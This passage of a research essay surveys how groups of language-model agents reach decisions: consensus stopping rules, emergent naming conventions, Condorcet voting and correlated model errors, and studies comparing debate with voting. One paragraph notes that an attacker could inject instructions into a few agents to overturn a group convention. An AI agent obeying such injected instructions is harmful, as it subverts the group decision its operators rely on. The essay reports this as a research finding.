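Ruan and colleagues compared Aegean with a baseline that waits for all agents to finish each round, has a preset limit on rounds, and picks the answer by majority vote. Aegean cut average waiting time by a factor of 1.2 to 20. It used less than a quarter as many tokens as the baseline on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, but about 88% as many on olympiad problems. Aegean's accuracy was 97% on GSM8K, compared with 98% for the baseline, and 47% on the olympiad problems, compared with 49.5%. Both scored 60% on AIME, a hard competition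 for school students. Some of the time saved comes from not waiting for slow agents. In AIME rounds, the fastest model took 5.8 seconds and the slowest took 370.6.

On GSM8K, requiring two rounds of agreement (β = 2) instead of one (β = 1) raised accuracy from 85% to about 98%. Requiring more rounds took longer without improving accuracy. In a group of five models working on olympiad problems, requiring three to agree gave the same accuracy as requiring four or five.

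Ruan and colleagues also prove that any later answer is at least as good as an earlier one, but I put little weight on the proof.

The proof assumes that an agent shown several solutions always produces one at least as good as the best of them. In the paper's test on AIME problems, Llama's accuracy rose from 3% to 54.4% after it read DeepSeek-R1's solutions, still below the 70% that DeepSeek-R1 scored by itself. The proof also assumes that faulty agents stop responding and never lie. Agents that share a mistake from the start can easily repeat it for two rounds.

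Deng, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Belief-Calibrated Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking for Complex NLP Tasks*, test for confidence instead of persistence. They measure an agent's "belief" as the probability its model assigned to its answer. The group stops when more than two-thirds of the agents give the same answer and those agents hold more than 80% of the total belief. The 80% figure comes from requiring the majority to have more than twice as many agents as the dissenters and more than twice their average belief, which makes its total belief more than four times theirs.

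Suppose five of seven agents agree, each with a belief of 0.9. If the two dissenters each have a belief of 0.4, the majority holds 85% of the total belief (4.5/5.3) and the group stops. If the dissenters are also at 0.9, the majority's share falls to 71% (4.5/6.3) and the discussion continues. The method then selects which opinions each agent reads. It favours those of confident agents and ensures that the least confident agent in the most uncertain camp reads an opposing opinion. After at most three rounds, the most common answer wins.

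With seven agents on Qwen2.5-7B, this method scored 80.6% on MATH, a set of competition problems, against 78.9% for the best rival method. Replacing the belief test with a plain two-thirds test lowered the score to 78.0%. On MMLU, the full method scored 78.5% against the best rival's 76.5%, a small gain given how much scores varied between samples of questions. Deng and colleagues found that agents agreed more when they heard only from supporters, but accuracy on MATH fell to 79.0%.

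The two stopping rules can give opposite results. A majority of confident agents can pass the belief test in one round and break up in the next. Aegean's test depends on whether the majority lasts, so agents who are unsure of their answer can still pass it. Neither rule checks the answer against anything outside the group, such as the result of a test with a removed user's account.

### Conventions that nobody chose

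*The emergence of consensus* (Baronchelli, 2018) defines a convention as a pattern of behaviour that is customary, expected and self-enforcing. For example, once everyone drives on the left, a driver who switches alone is worse off. Baronchelli calls agreement on a convention spontaneous when no central institution produces it and the individuals are not trying to reach agreement across the whole population.

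*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether language-model agents form conventions in this way. In each step of its "naming game", two of 24 agents meet at random and each picks a letter from a list of ten. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't. Agents remember their last five meetings but aren't told that they belong to a larger group.

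All four models tested settled on a single letter. Three did so within about 15 population rounds (a round is as many meetings as there are agents), while the oldest, Llama 2, took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also converged. In a version with only two letters, Llama 3.1 agents repeated a letter 99.4% of the time after a match and switched 97.3% of the time after a mismatch, so a letter that gained a small lead spread quickly.

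However, the agents developed a bias toward one letter as they interacted. Llama 3.1 agents with no memories chose almost evenly between Q and M, but by their third meeting they chose M about 56% of the time, because they reacted differently to histories that were identical except that the letters were swapped. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then the reverse, chose M next with probability 0.85. With the letters swapped, it chose Q with probability only 0.45. Testing only a single agent's first move would have missed this bias.

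Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the bias depends on group size. They recorded each model's probabilities for every possible memory and used them to simulate groups too large to run directly. As groups grew, they favoured one word more strongly, until every group that converged chose it. This took two agents for one model and pair of words, and about ten thousand for another. Interaction could also reverse a preference. Single Llama agents leaned towards "straight" over "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Trials with a few agents can therefore show mixed outcomes, or the opposite tendency, when a large deployment would end the same way every time.

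### A thousand agents and two meaningless options

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) studies still larger groups of agents, run with real model calls. Half the agents start with one of two arbitrary options and half with the other. At each step, one agent sees a list of everyone else's current choices and picks an option. It has no memory, gets no reward, and isn't told to agree.

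Let $m$ be the share of agents backing the first option minus the share backing the second. For nearly all of the ten models, the probability of choosing the first option closely followed

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[1 + \tanh(Fm)],$$

where $F$ is the "majority force", the strength of the pull towards the more popular option. If 30 of 50 agents back the first option, $m$ is 0.2. An agent then chooses that option 50% of the time with $F = 0$, 60% with $F = 1$ and 77% with $F = 3$.

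The same formula describes magnets, in which neighbouring atoms tend to line up, and De Marzo and colleagues used the physics of magnets to predict when a group of $N$ agents becomes unanimous. If $F$ is below 1, the group stays divided. If $F$ is between 1 and about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, the group leans to one side but would take impractically long to become unanimous. Above that, it becomes unanimous quickly. The upper threshold is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for a thousand. For most models, $F$ also shrinks as the group grows, which limits how large a group can be and still agree.

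That limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest size tested. In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo became unanimous in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. More capable models generally reached consensus in larger groups. However, all these models date from 2024 or earlier, and the thousand-agent timing for GPT-4 Turbo comes from a single run.

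De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with the roughly 200 people that an informal human group can hold together. The comparison favours the agents, who see a complete list of what everyone else has chosen, as people rarely do. Baronchelli's survey classes telling individuals how popular each option is as a form of central influence, so by that standard this agreement is less spontaneous than the naming game's. The task is also much easier than the one Berdoz and colleagues set, in which agents had to settle on one of dozens of numbers and recognise when everyone had done so. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, a news report on the journal version, Öz (2026) points out that the experiment did not test whether agents can resist a wrong majority.

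The options also had to be meaningless, because when De Marzo and colleagues used "yes" and "no", the models favoured "yes" so strongly that randomly swapping the labels could not cancel the bias. Agents asked to approve or reject a software change may well have a similar bias.

### How few agents can overturn a convention

Flint Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds once everyone has adopted it. They introduced committed agents, which always used the other name, and looked for the smallest share that could convert the rest. Experiments with people have put this share at about 25%. Among the models, it ranged from 2% for Llama 3, or about one agent in 48, to 67% for Llama 2. Llama 3.1 groups that started on their less favoured name abandoned it without any committed agents.

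Much of this range depends on which name the group already uses. It takes many committed agents to replace a name the group would probably have chosen anyway, but few to replace a less favoured one. The measured share also depends on how each study defines success. Flint Ashery and colleagues mostly required the group to convert within 30 population rounds, whereas *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) uses the smallest share that converts the group in at least half of 200 simulated runs.

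Below the critical share, the group settled into a mixture of the two names. Flint Ashery and colleagues warn that an attacker could exploit these tipping points by injecting instructions into some of the agents. Such an attack need not break any of the group's voting rules, because conventions form without a vote.

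## Voting, and why copies of one model are not independent voters

A group that needs a definite decision can count votes. The classic reason to trust the count is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right, and it has three premises:

- Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong.
- The voters' errors are independent, so one voter's mistake does not make another's any more likely.
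- Everyone votes sincerely for the answer they believe is right.

If each voter is right with probability $p$, a majority of an odd number $n$ of voters is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

When $p$ is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the group grows. Suppose each voter is right 70% of the time. In a group of three, all are right with probability 0.343 and exactly two with probability 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. With eleven voters, the majority is right about 92% of the time. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of eleven only 25%.

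### Competence and sincerity

An agent can be right on 70% of questions overall and still get most questions of one kind wrong. Suppose the model behind the website's reviewers tends to overlook what happens when an employee loses access. Each reviewer is then worse than chance on that question, so adding reviewers makes the flaw more likely to get through. The owner usually doesn't know in advance which questions have this problem.

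Agents that share a principal have little reason to vote insincerely, but agents that represent rival companies may have plenty. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, any deterministic voting rule under which at least three options can win either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes gives a voter an incentive to misreport its preferences.

*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether language models can find such ballots. In each of 600 small elections, a program tries every ballot the model could cast to see which gives it the best outcome. The paper reports no results for any language model, so how often agents would vote this way is still unknown.

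### Counting effective voters

Agents depart furthest from the theorem on independence. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much this matters. If $r$ is the correlation between any two voters' errors (0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together), then $n$ voters carry about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent ones. The formula comes from the variance of an average. Averaging $n$ independent votes divides the variance by $n$, but correlation multiplies what is left by $1 + (n-1)r$. Eleven voters with $r = 0.5$ therefore count as $11/6$, or slightly fewer than two. Adding more can never bring the count above $1/r$, which here is exactly two.

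The formula treats every pair of voters as equally correlated. It also measures how much the average vote varies, which does not determine how often the majority is right. To see the difference, suppose eleven agents are each right on 70% of questions, and consider two ways in which their errors might overlap:

- Impossible questions: every agent fails on 10% of the questions. On the rest, each is right 78% of the time, independently of the others.
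- Misleading questions: on a quarter of the questions, each agent is right only 30% of the time. On the rest, each is right 83% of the time.

In both cases $r$ is about 0.25, so the eleven agents count as about three independent voters. Yet the majority is right 88% of the time with the impossible questions and 77% with the misleading ones. Making the group very large would raise accuracy to 90% with the impossible questions but lower it to 75% with the misleading ones, because the majority would then get nearly every misleading question wrong.

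In a group of three or more models, individual error rates and pairwise correlations are not enough to determine how often all the models fail together (Chen, 2026, *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*). A vote can only pick an answer that some model gave, so if all the models fail together at rate β, the vote's accuracy cannot exceed $1-\beta$. Chen tested 67 models on 330 competition maths problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). A standard statistical model fitted to their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but Chen also found more joint failures than predicted on programming problems.

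The format of the questions also affects how often all the models fail together. Chen gave models 79 graduate-level science questions in multiple-choice form, and for each question, at least one model chose the right answer. When Chen removed the answer options, there were ten questions that no model got right. Much of the research on voting agents uses multiple-choice exams, so it may understate how often a whole group fails on open-ended work.

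### How often models make the same mistakes

Copies of one model can make very similar choices even when they are free to differ. In an early version of its game-building experiment, Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time, and 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When Anthropic asked each agent in a group to build something impressive, over half chose one of two kinds of program, and agents with similar projects hit similar failures. Agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, all switched to betrayal at the same time, which lowered everyone's score.

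A branch name can't be wrong, so these cases show shared habits more than shared errors. The agents also had nearly identical instructions. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different makers.

Chen measured an error correlation of 0.80 between repeated answers from one model, compared with 0.42 between different models of similar accuracy. At a correlation of 0.80, eleven copies would count as about 1.2 independent voters.

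Using different models therefore helps, but their mistakes still overlap a good deal. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on a multiple-choice exam with three wrong options per question. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Some overlap is unavoidable because one wrong option is often more plausible than the others. The overlap was greater for models from the same company and, on a larger leaderboard, also for models with the same architecture. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even after the analysis accounted for these connections.

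In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, barely above the best single judge's 71.8%. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%.

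Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independence would predict about 0.02%. Some of these errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagree. But ambiguity does not explain everything, since the panel was still equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges on items where at least 80% of people agreed.

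Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.456. Rewording the prompt made almost no difference, but Kohli changed it for all nine judges at once, so the experiment didn't test whether giving each judge a different prompt would help.

Forecasting errors appear to overlap even more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is loose. An unexpected event also makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reason differently.

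### The main voting rules

Suppose the company now has nine reviewers, who choose between storing access rights for ten minutes, for one minute or not at all. Four rank the options in that order. Two prefer one minute, then no storage, then ten minutes. The other three prefer no storage, then one minute, then ten minutes.

| Rule | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality (simple voting) | Each agent votes for one option, and the most votes win | Ten minutes, with four votes |
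| Majority | An option needs more than half of the votes | No decision |
| Supermajority | An option needs a larger share, such as two-thirds | No decision |
| Unanimity | Every agent must support the same option | No decision |
| Ranked, by points (Borda) | A first place earns two points here, a second place one | One minute, 11 points to 8 and 8 |
| Ranked, by instant runoff | The option with the fewest first places drops out, and its votes pass to the next choice | No storage, by five votes to four |
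| Ranked, by pairs (Copeland) | Each option meets each other option in a separate majority vote | One minute, which beats both others |
| Approval | Each agent supports every option it finds acceptable | One minute, if everyone approves their top two |
| Cumulative | Each agent divides a fixed number of points among the options as it likes | Ten minutes, if its supporters give it everything and the rest split their points about evenly between the other two |

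The same opinions can make any of the three options win, or none. Voters can also do better by voting insincerely. Under plurality, the three reviewers who want no storage get their last choice. If all three vote for the one-minute option instead, it wins five to four and they get their second choice.

Voting rules also differ in how often they produce ties. *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) describes an experiment in which four agents with different teaching roles proposed replies to a simulated student and voted on which to send. A fixed ranking of the roles broke ties in 14% of approval votes, 10% of simple votes, 5% of ranked votes and 3% of cumulative votes. The agent responsible for making students reflect on their own thinking won 113 of 236 turns under cumulative voting and 43 of 223 under ranked voting.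 Since Qiu and Gill ran separate conversations for each rule, some of that difference could come from the conversations.

### Experiments that change only the rule

Many comparisons of voting rules also change the agents or the discussion. *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) tried to isolate the rule's effect. Three agents running the same Llama 3 model, each with a different expert persona, answered questions from six tests. In the voting conditions, the agents talked for three rounds and then used simple, ranked, approval or cumulative voting. In the consensus conditions, they took turns improving an answer and saying whether they agreed with the previous one, until they reached a majority, a supermajority or unanimity.

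The table gives average scores out of 100 for two models, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion. The averages exclude approval voting, as Kaesberg and colleagues did, because it so often failed to produce a decision.

| Test | Voting, 8B | Consensus, 8B | Voting, 70B | Consensus, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 |
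| GPQA (specialist science) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (finding answers in a text) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 |
| StrategyQA (several steps of inference) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 |
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 |

Kaesberg and colleagues recommend consensus for tests of knowledge and voting for tests of reasoning. The small model's averages fit that advice, but voting's huge lead on the murder mysteries arose largely because the model had trouble following the instructions when working alone or under a consensus rule. The larger model followed them, and it did slightly better with consensus. Most of the larger model's other gaps between voting and consensus are small enough to be chance. Voting has a large advantage for both models only on SQuAD 2.0. Even there, the small model did better with consensus on questions whose answer was missing from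 the text, apparently because having to agree made agents less likely to invent an answer.

In the experiment, consensus groups stopped after 1.42 rounds on average, compared with 3.38 for voting groups, so some of the differences may come from the length of the discussion rather than the decision rule.

Under approval voting, 59% of discussions on MMLU ended without a decision, because the agents tended to approve every answer and so produced ties. An agent that approves everything to be agreeable doesn't show the group which answer it believes. Voting rules that force a choice avoid this problem.

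*Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), a master's thesis, reports the same results and adds some further tests. (One summary box reverses the advice on knowledge and reasoning, contradicting the thesis's own tables.) On hard maths problems, the larger model scored 26.7% when a single agent reasoned step by step. Groups scored 23.2% with consensus, 19.2% when a fresh agent judged and wrote the final answer, and 12.0% with voting. Revealing who had proposed each answer, or adding the agents' confidence scores, made no clear difference. Voting took very roughly fifteen times as long to compute as the single agent, and consensus about five times as long.

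Keeping the agents apart helped more than most changes to the decision rule. When each agent drafted its own answer and saw only the others' solutions from the previous round, average accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 58.3% to 65.7%. Commit-reveal voting similarly separates agents by sealing their ballots until everyone has voted. This stops them from copying one another, but copies of one model can still make the same mistake separately.

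### Majorities that contradict one another

Voting becomes harder when a decision depends on several linked questions. Suppose three research agents must decide whether to accept a claim, and all agree to accept it only if the source is reliable and the claim follows from what the source says.

| | Is the source reliable? | Does the claim follow? | Accept the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
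| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Majorities of two to one hold that the source is reliable, that the claim follows from it, and that the claim should be rejected. These three positions are inconsistent, even though each agent's own views are consistent. An orchestrator that polled the agents on each question separately could end up with a report that contradicts itself.

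This problem, known as the discursive dilemma, extends beyond majority voting. In 2002, the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that for linked questions like these, no procedure that treats all members alike and all questions alike can turn every possible set of consistent individual judgements into a complete and consistent group judgement.

A group can avoid this contradiction by giving some questions priority. It can vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion from the results, which here means accepting the claim. It can instead vote only on the conclusion, which means rejecting the claim without an agreed reason.

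The choice also affects accuracy. Suppose each agent is right 70% of the time on each premise, with independent errors, and the claim deserves acceptance. Three agents will accept it 61% of the time if they vote on the premises, compared with about 49% if they vote on the conclusion. With eleven agents, the figures are 85% and 47%. Adding voters doesn't help when they vote on the conclusion, because each agent judges both premises correctly only 49% of the time, just below Condorcet's threshold.

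Voting on the premises also makes a group more likely to accept a claim it should reject. If one premise is false, three agents wrongly accept the claim 17% of the time if they vote on the premises and 11% of the time if they vote on the conclusion. A group that controls access to medical records might reasonably prefer to vote on the conclusion.

### Mixing models, and what it costs

One remedy for the errors that copies share is to use different models, which works best when the models are about equally good. Chen found that combining three answers from different models of similar accuracy beat combining three answers from the best single model by 2.7 percentage points on average. The gain was positive in all 60 splits of the data, but on a set of maths problems where the models' errors were more alike, it was 2.0 points and could have been due to chance.

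Adding weaker models can easily reduce accuracy by more than this. Suppose one agent is right 90% of the time and two others 60%, all independently. Their majority is right only 79% of the time, because the weaker two can outvote the strong one. Chen tried all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, the majority scored 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard exam and 2 points below on an easier mix of tests. Giving better models more weight requires knowing which models are better, and even weights based on the correct answers raised the accuracy of Kohli's panel only from 72.0% to 72.2%.

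Models from different companies can also make correlated errors. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most correlated pairs combined models from different companies, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the effective count from 2.18 to 1.93, because the best judges tended to fail on the same items.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why lower correlation can bring so little benefit. If two reviewers accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the share of false claims that both accept is

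$$FA = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

Suppose two reviewers each accept 30% of false claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both reviewers accept the same false claim 16.6% of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 14.5%, but leaving it at 0.36 and reducing each reviewer's error rate to 25% lowers it to 13.0%.

Gorbett and colleagues measured the two correlations in this example, one for pairs of models within a family and one for pairs across families. They studied 15 models and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity. Same-family pairs jointly accepted 9.8% of false claims, and mixed pairs 8.9%. With another way of reading the verdicts, mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%. A second model's lower accuracy can therefore cancel the benefit of choosing it from a different family.

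Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model about a claim and, separately, its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. Two models that accept both statements must share an error. In one comparison of written answers, as many as 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and this check could prove that at least 11% were. The check cannot catch models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, because their answers look just like correct ones.

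## Deliberation: when discussion among agents improves a decision

Before a group decides, deliberation can bring out a fact that only one agent knows or an argument that would change the others' minds. A vote alone cannot use either, because it only combines the answers that agents already have.

Agents also talk for other reasons. In a negotiation, agents with different principals trade concessions, and an agent can accept a deal without believing anything new. In plain message passing, one agent gives another a task or a result, such as a subagent's search results, and neither has to reconsider anything. In debate before a judge, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, two agents argue opposite sides and the judge decides. The debaters don't have to change their minds, so the method depends on how well the judge can tell good arguments from bad ones.

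### Multi-agent debate, step by step

Most research on deliberation among language models studies multi-agent debate, which despite its name usually has no fixed sides and no judge. It goes back to *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023), which reported better factual accuracy and mathematical reasoning than a single agent achieved. The usual procedure is:

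1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. A program shows each agent the question again, along with the other agents' latest answers and reasoning.
3. All the agents revise their answers at the same time.
4. The group repeats steps 2 and 3 for a set number of rounds.
5. A majority vote on the last answers decides.

Suppose three agents answer a maths problem with 12, 12 and 15, and 15 is right. The first two may read the third agent's working, find the step they missed and switch to 15. Or the third agent may see that it is outnumbered and switch to 12.

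A debating group makes several attempts at a problem as well as discussing it, so comparing it with a single agent doesn't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of extra attempts. A better comparison is with a vote on the agents' initial answers, before any discussion.

### The argument that voting does the work

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, make that comparison and offer a mathematical explanation of the result. Their argument has three main premises:

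- An agent's belief is a set of weights on the possible answers, and it gives each answer with a probability proportional to its weight.
- After reading other agents' answers, an agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for each agent that gave it. The reasons make no difference.
- An agent's belief in the right answer equals the average belief of the agents whose answers it reads, itself included. This is true at the start if the agents are copies of one model and all read one another.

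Let $A$ be an agent's total weight and $p$ the share of it on the right answer. The agent reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right, so its new belief is

$$p' = \frac{pA + c}{A + n}.$$

By the third premise, the answers it reads are right with average probability $p$, so the expected value of $c$ is $np$. Therefore

$$E[p'] = \frac{pA + np}{A+n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Discussion may move a particular group towards or away from the right answer, but on average it makes the members no more likely to be right.

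Suppose five agents each put three units of weight on the right answer and two on a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers they read are right, which leaves each agent's belief in the right answer at $(3+3)/(5+5) = 0.6$. If four of the answers happen to be right, every agent's belief rises to 0.7, and if only two are right, it falls to 0.5. A majority vote on the first answers is right 68% of the time. A vote after one round of discussion is right about 67% of the time, because all five agents have now read the same five answers and any bad luck in the first round affects them all.

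Choi and colleagues also prove that, as the group grows, the vote becomes almost certain to be right if the right answer is each agent's most likely answer, even if each agent gives it less than half the time. The result doesn't cover questions on which a model's most likely answer is wrong.

### How well the experiments fit

In the main experiments, five copies of a small model answered questions from seven tests covering arithmetic, school maths, medicine, logic, everyday reasoning and which replies people prefer. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

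| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1 | 62.0 |
| Vote on the first answers | 76.9 | 72.4 |
| Debate, everyone reads everyone, two rounds | 73.8 | 69.3 |
| The same, five rounds | 70.5 | 67.6 |
| Debate, each agent reads only some others, two rounds | 73.3 | 69.9 |
| Debate, a central agent merges the answers, two rounds | 65.5 | 60.9 |

Voting has the higher average for both models, but with Qwen its lead comes from the two calculation tests. On the other five tests, two rounds of debate in which every agent read every other agent's responses averaged 70.3%, compared with 69.1% for voting. With Llama, voting also led on those five, by 66.1% to 64.7%. The two methods therefore performed about equally outside calculation, which still counts against debate because it takes more computation.

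Choi and colleagues report that the agents' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. The theorem has more trouble explaining the arithmetic results, where Qwen agents scored 81% alone and 99% by voting, but only 67% after five rounds of debate. If debate left accuracy unchanged on average, it shouldn't have produced a drop as large as 81% to 67%, so the agents were probably talking one another out of right answers.

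A larger Qwen model scored nearly the same on school maths with voting (94.3%) as with two rounds of debate (94.0%). In medicine, agents with different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, did a little better with debate (84.2% against 82.4%).

In another version, a program with access to the answer key prevented any agent from abandoning a right answer. Qwen's average rose to about 83% after five rounds, above the 77% it reached by voting, so the groups did produce right answers that they later lost. Without an answer key, Choi and colleagues tried using the majority answer as a guide, either letting agents keep answers that matched it or making them adopt it 30% of the time. These groups averaged between 74% and 76%, which was better than ordinary debate but no better than voting at the start.

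### When a reason counts for more than an answer

The second premise, that agents only count answers, fails when agents can check the reasoning behind an answer. For example, one reviewer of the company website might post a test showing that a removed employee can open a confidential page. The small Llama model in Ruan and colleagues' experiment also did far better on competition problems after reading a stronger model's solutions.

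That case breaks the third premise too, because the models were unequal. If an agent's peers are right with average probability $\bar p$, its expected belief after reading them becomes

$$E[p'] = \frac{pA + n\bar p}{A+n},$$

which lies between its own belief and theirs. Weak agents gain from reading strong ones, and strong agents lose from reading weak ones. Choi and colleagues extend the theorem to mixed groups by showing that a measure for the group as a whole remains a martingale, but this still assumes that agents weigh answers and ignore reasons.

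Discussion can also help if the agents hold different facts. This is mostly not the case in the benchmarks used in *Debate or Vote*, because every agent reads the same question. Copies of one model can still notice different things in the question by chance. But on hard questions, an agent that couldn't find the right argument may also fail to recognise it when another agent presents it.

### Comparisons from 2026

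A fair test of discussion would give the alternative the same computing budget. *The Cost Of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) comes closest to this. It tested teams of ten copies of a small model on hard maths and exam questions. Some teams debated for three rounds, while in the comparison condition agents corrected their own answers without seeing anyone else's. A further control gave agents reasoning from unrelated problems, to test whether any extra text would disturb their answers. Isolated self-correction did better than debate, and debate often did worse than a single isolated model. All three models tested had seven or eight billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

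*L-MAD* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results in law. The task was to decide whether each of 264 statements followed from a given article of the Japanese Civil Code. Three agents with different expert personas discussed each statement, then decided by consensus or by a ranked vote. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

| Model | One answer | Vote on three separate answers | Discussion, then consensus | Discussion, then vote |
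|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 80.9 | 80.7 | 88.5 | 84.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.6 | 83.0 | 87.2 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.2 | 90.0 | 88.6 | 85.2 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 71.9 | 73.1 | 64.5 | 68.5 |

Nguyen and colleagues conclude that discussion helps capable models that still have room to improve, does little for the best models, and makes weak ones worse. Their conclusion fits the table, but they based it on four models and reached it after seeing the results.

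I also doubt that the gains all come from discussion. The comparison vote used only three answers, fewer than a group produces over several rounds. It also used a low-randomness setting that makes a model's repeated answers nearly identical, so the vote had little to combine. In one successful case from the published transcripts, the group caught an exception in Article 102 that an agent working alone had overlooked. But the first agent to speak had already noticed the exception, and the other two merely agreed. No agent in the transcript corrected a mistake, though the personas may have helped the first one read more carefully.

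Discussion can lead a group from a correct answer to a wrong one. In one case, all three agents at first correctly accepted a statement that a creditor holding land as security pays the land's management costs "unless the contract provides otherwise". In the second round, one agent objected that the legal article does not contain those words. The other two repeated the objection, and the group wrongly rejected the statement. When Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell with more rounds of discussion and rose slightly with more agents.

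The data in the largest of these studies are more favorable to discussion than its conclusions are. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, ran 7,300 tasks with open-weight models and classified what went wrong in 3,211 failed debates of more than one round. They found that 94.9% of these debates failed to recover from an error. That figure is less informative than it sounds, since a debate that ends in a wrong answer has usually failed to recover from some error.

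Reasoning errors occurred in 35% of the failed debates and 35% of the 500 successful debates used for comparison. But agents settled on an answer too early in 71% of the failed debates and only 20% of the successful ones. Many of these failures emerged in the second round, when agents first saw one another's answers.

Pitre and colleagues also recorded how often the first majority was right and whether the final answer was. Adding up their categories gives a direct comparison between the group's position before and after discussion:

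| Test | Right before discussion | Right after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| FinQA (financial reports) | 36.8% | 47.7% |
| HotpotQA (combining documents) | 41.3% | 61.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 54.3% | 66.0% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 7.2% | 63.0% |
| MuSiQue (several linked facts) | 21.1% | 35.6% |
| Ethics (moral judgements) | 70.5% | 61.5% |

Groups did better after discussion on five of the six tests. This doesn't refute *Debate or Vote*, because agents in this study could decline to answer at first, and some could look up documents. The medical groups' initial scores were so low that many may have started without an answer. Still, these figures don't suggest that discussion is useless. The exception was ethics, where agents had no document or calculation to appeal to. There, correct minorities gave way to the majority in 28.8% of debates and changed the group's answer in only 1.9%.

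### Facts that only one member holds

Voting doesn't help if every member's own information favours the wrong option. Suppose four agents are choosing between two flats. They all know the same three advantages of flat A. Flat B has four advantages, but each agent knows only one, and no two agents know the same one. Each agent sees A ahead by three to one, so they would all vote for A. They can discover that B is ahead by four to three only if they pool their facts.

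Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In 1985, Stasser and Titus found that people in such groups tend to discuss mostly what everyone already knows. Anthropic gave groups of four Claude agents similar choices about hiring, investments and property, with 400 episodes for each model. The agents discussed the options and then voted.

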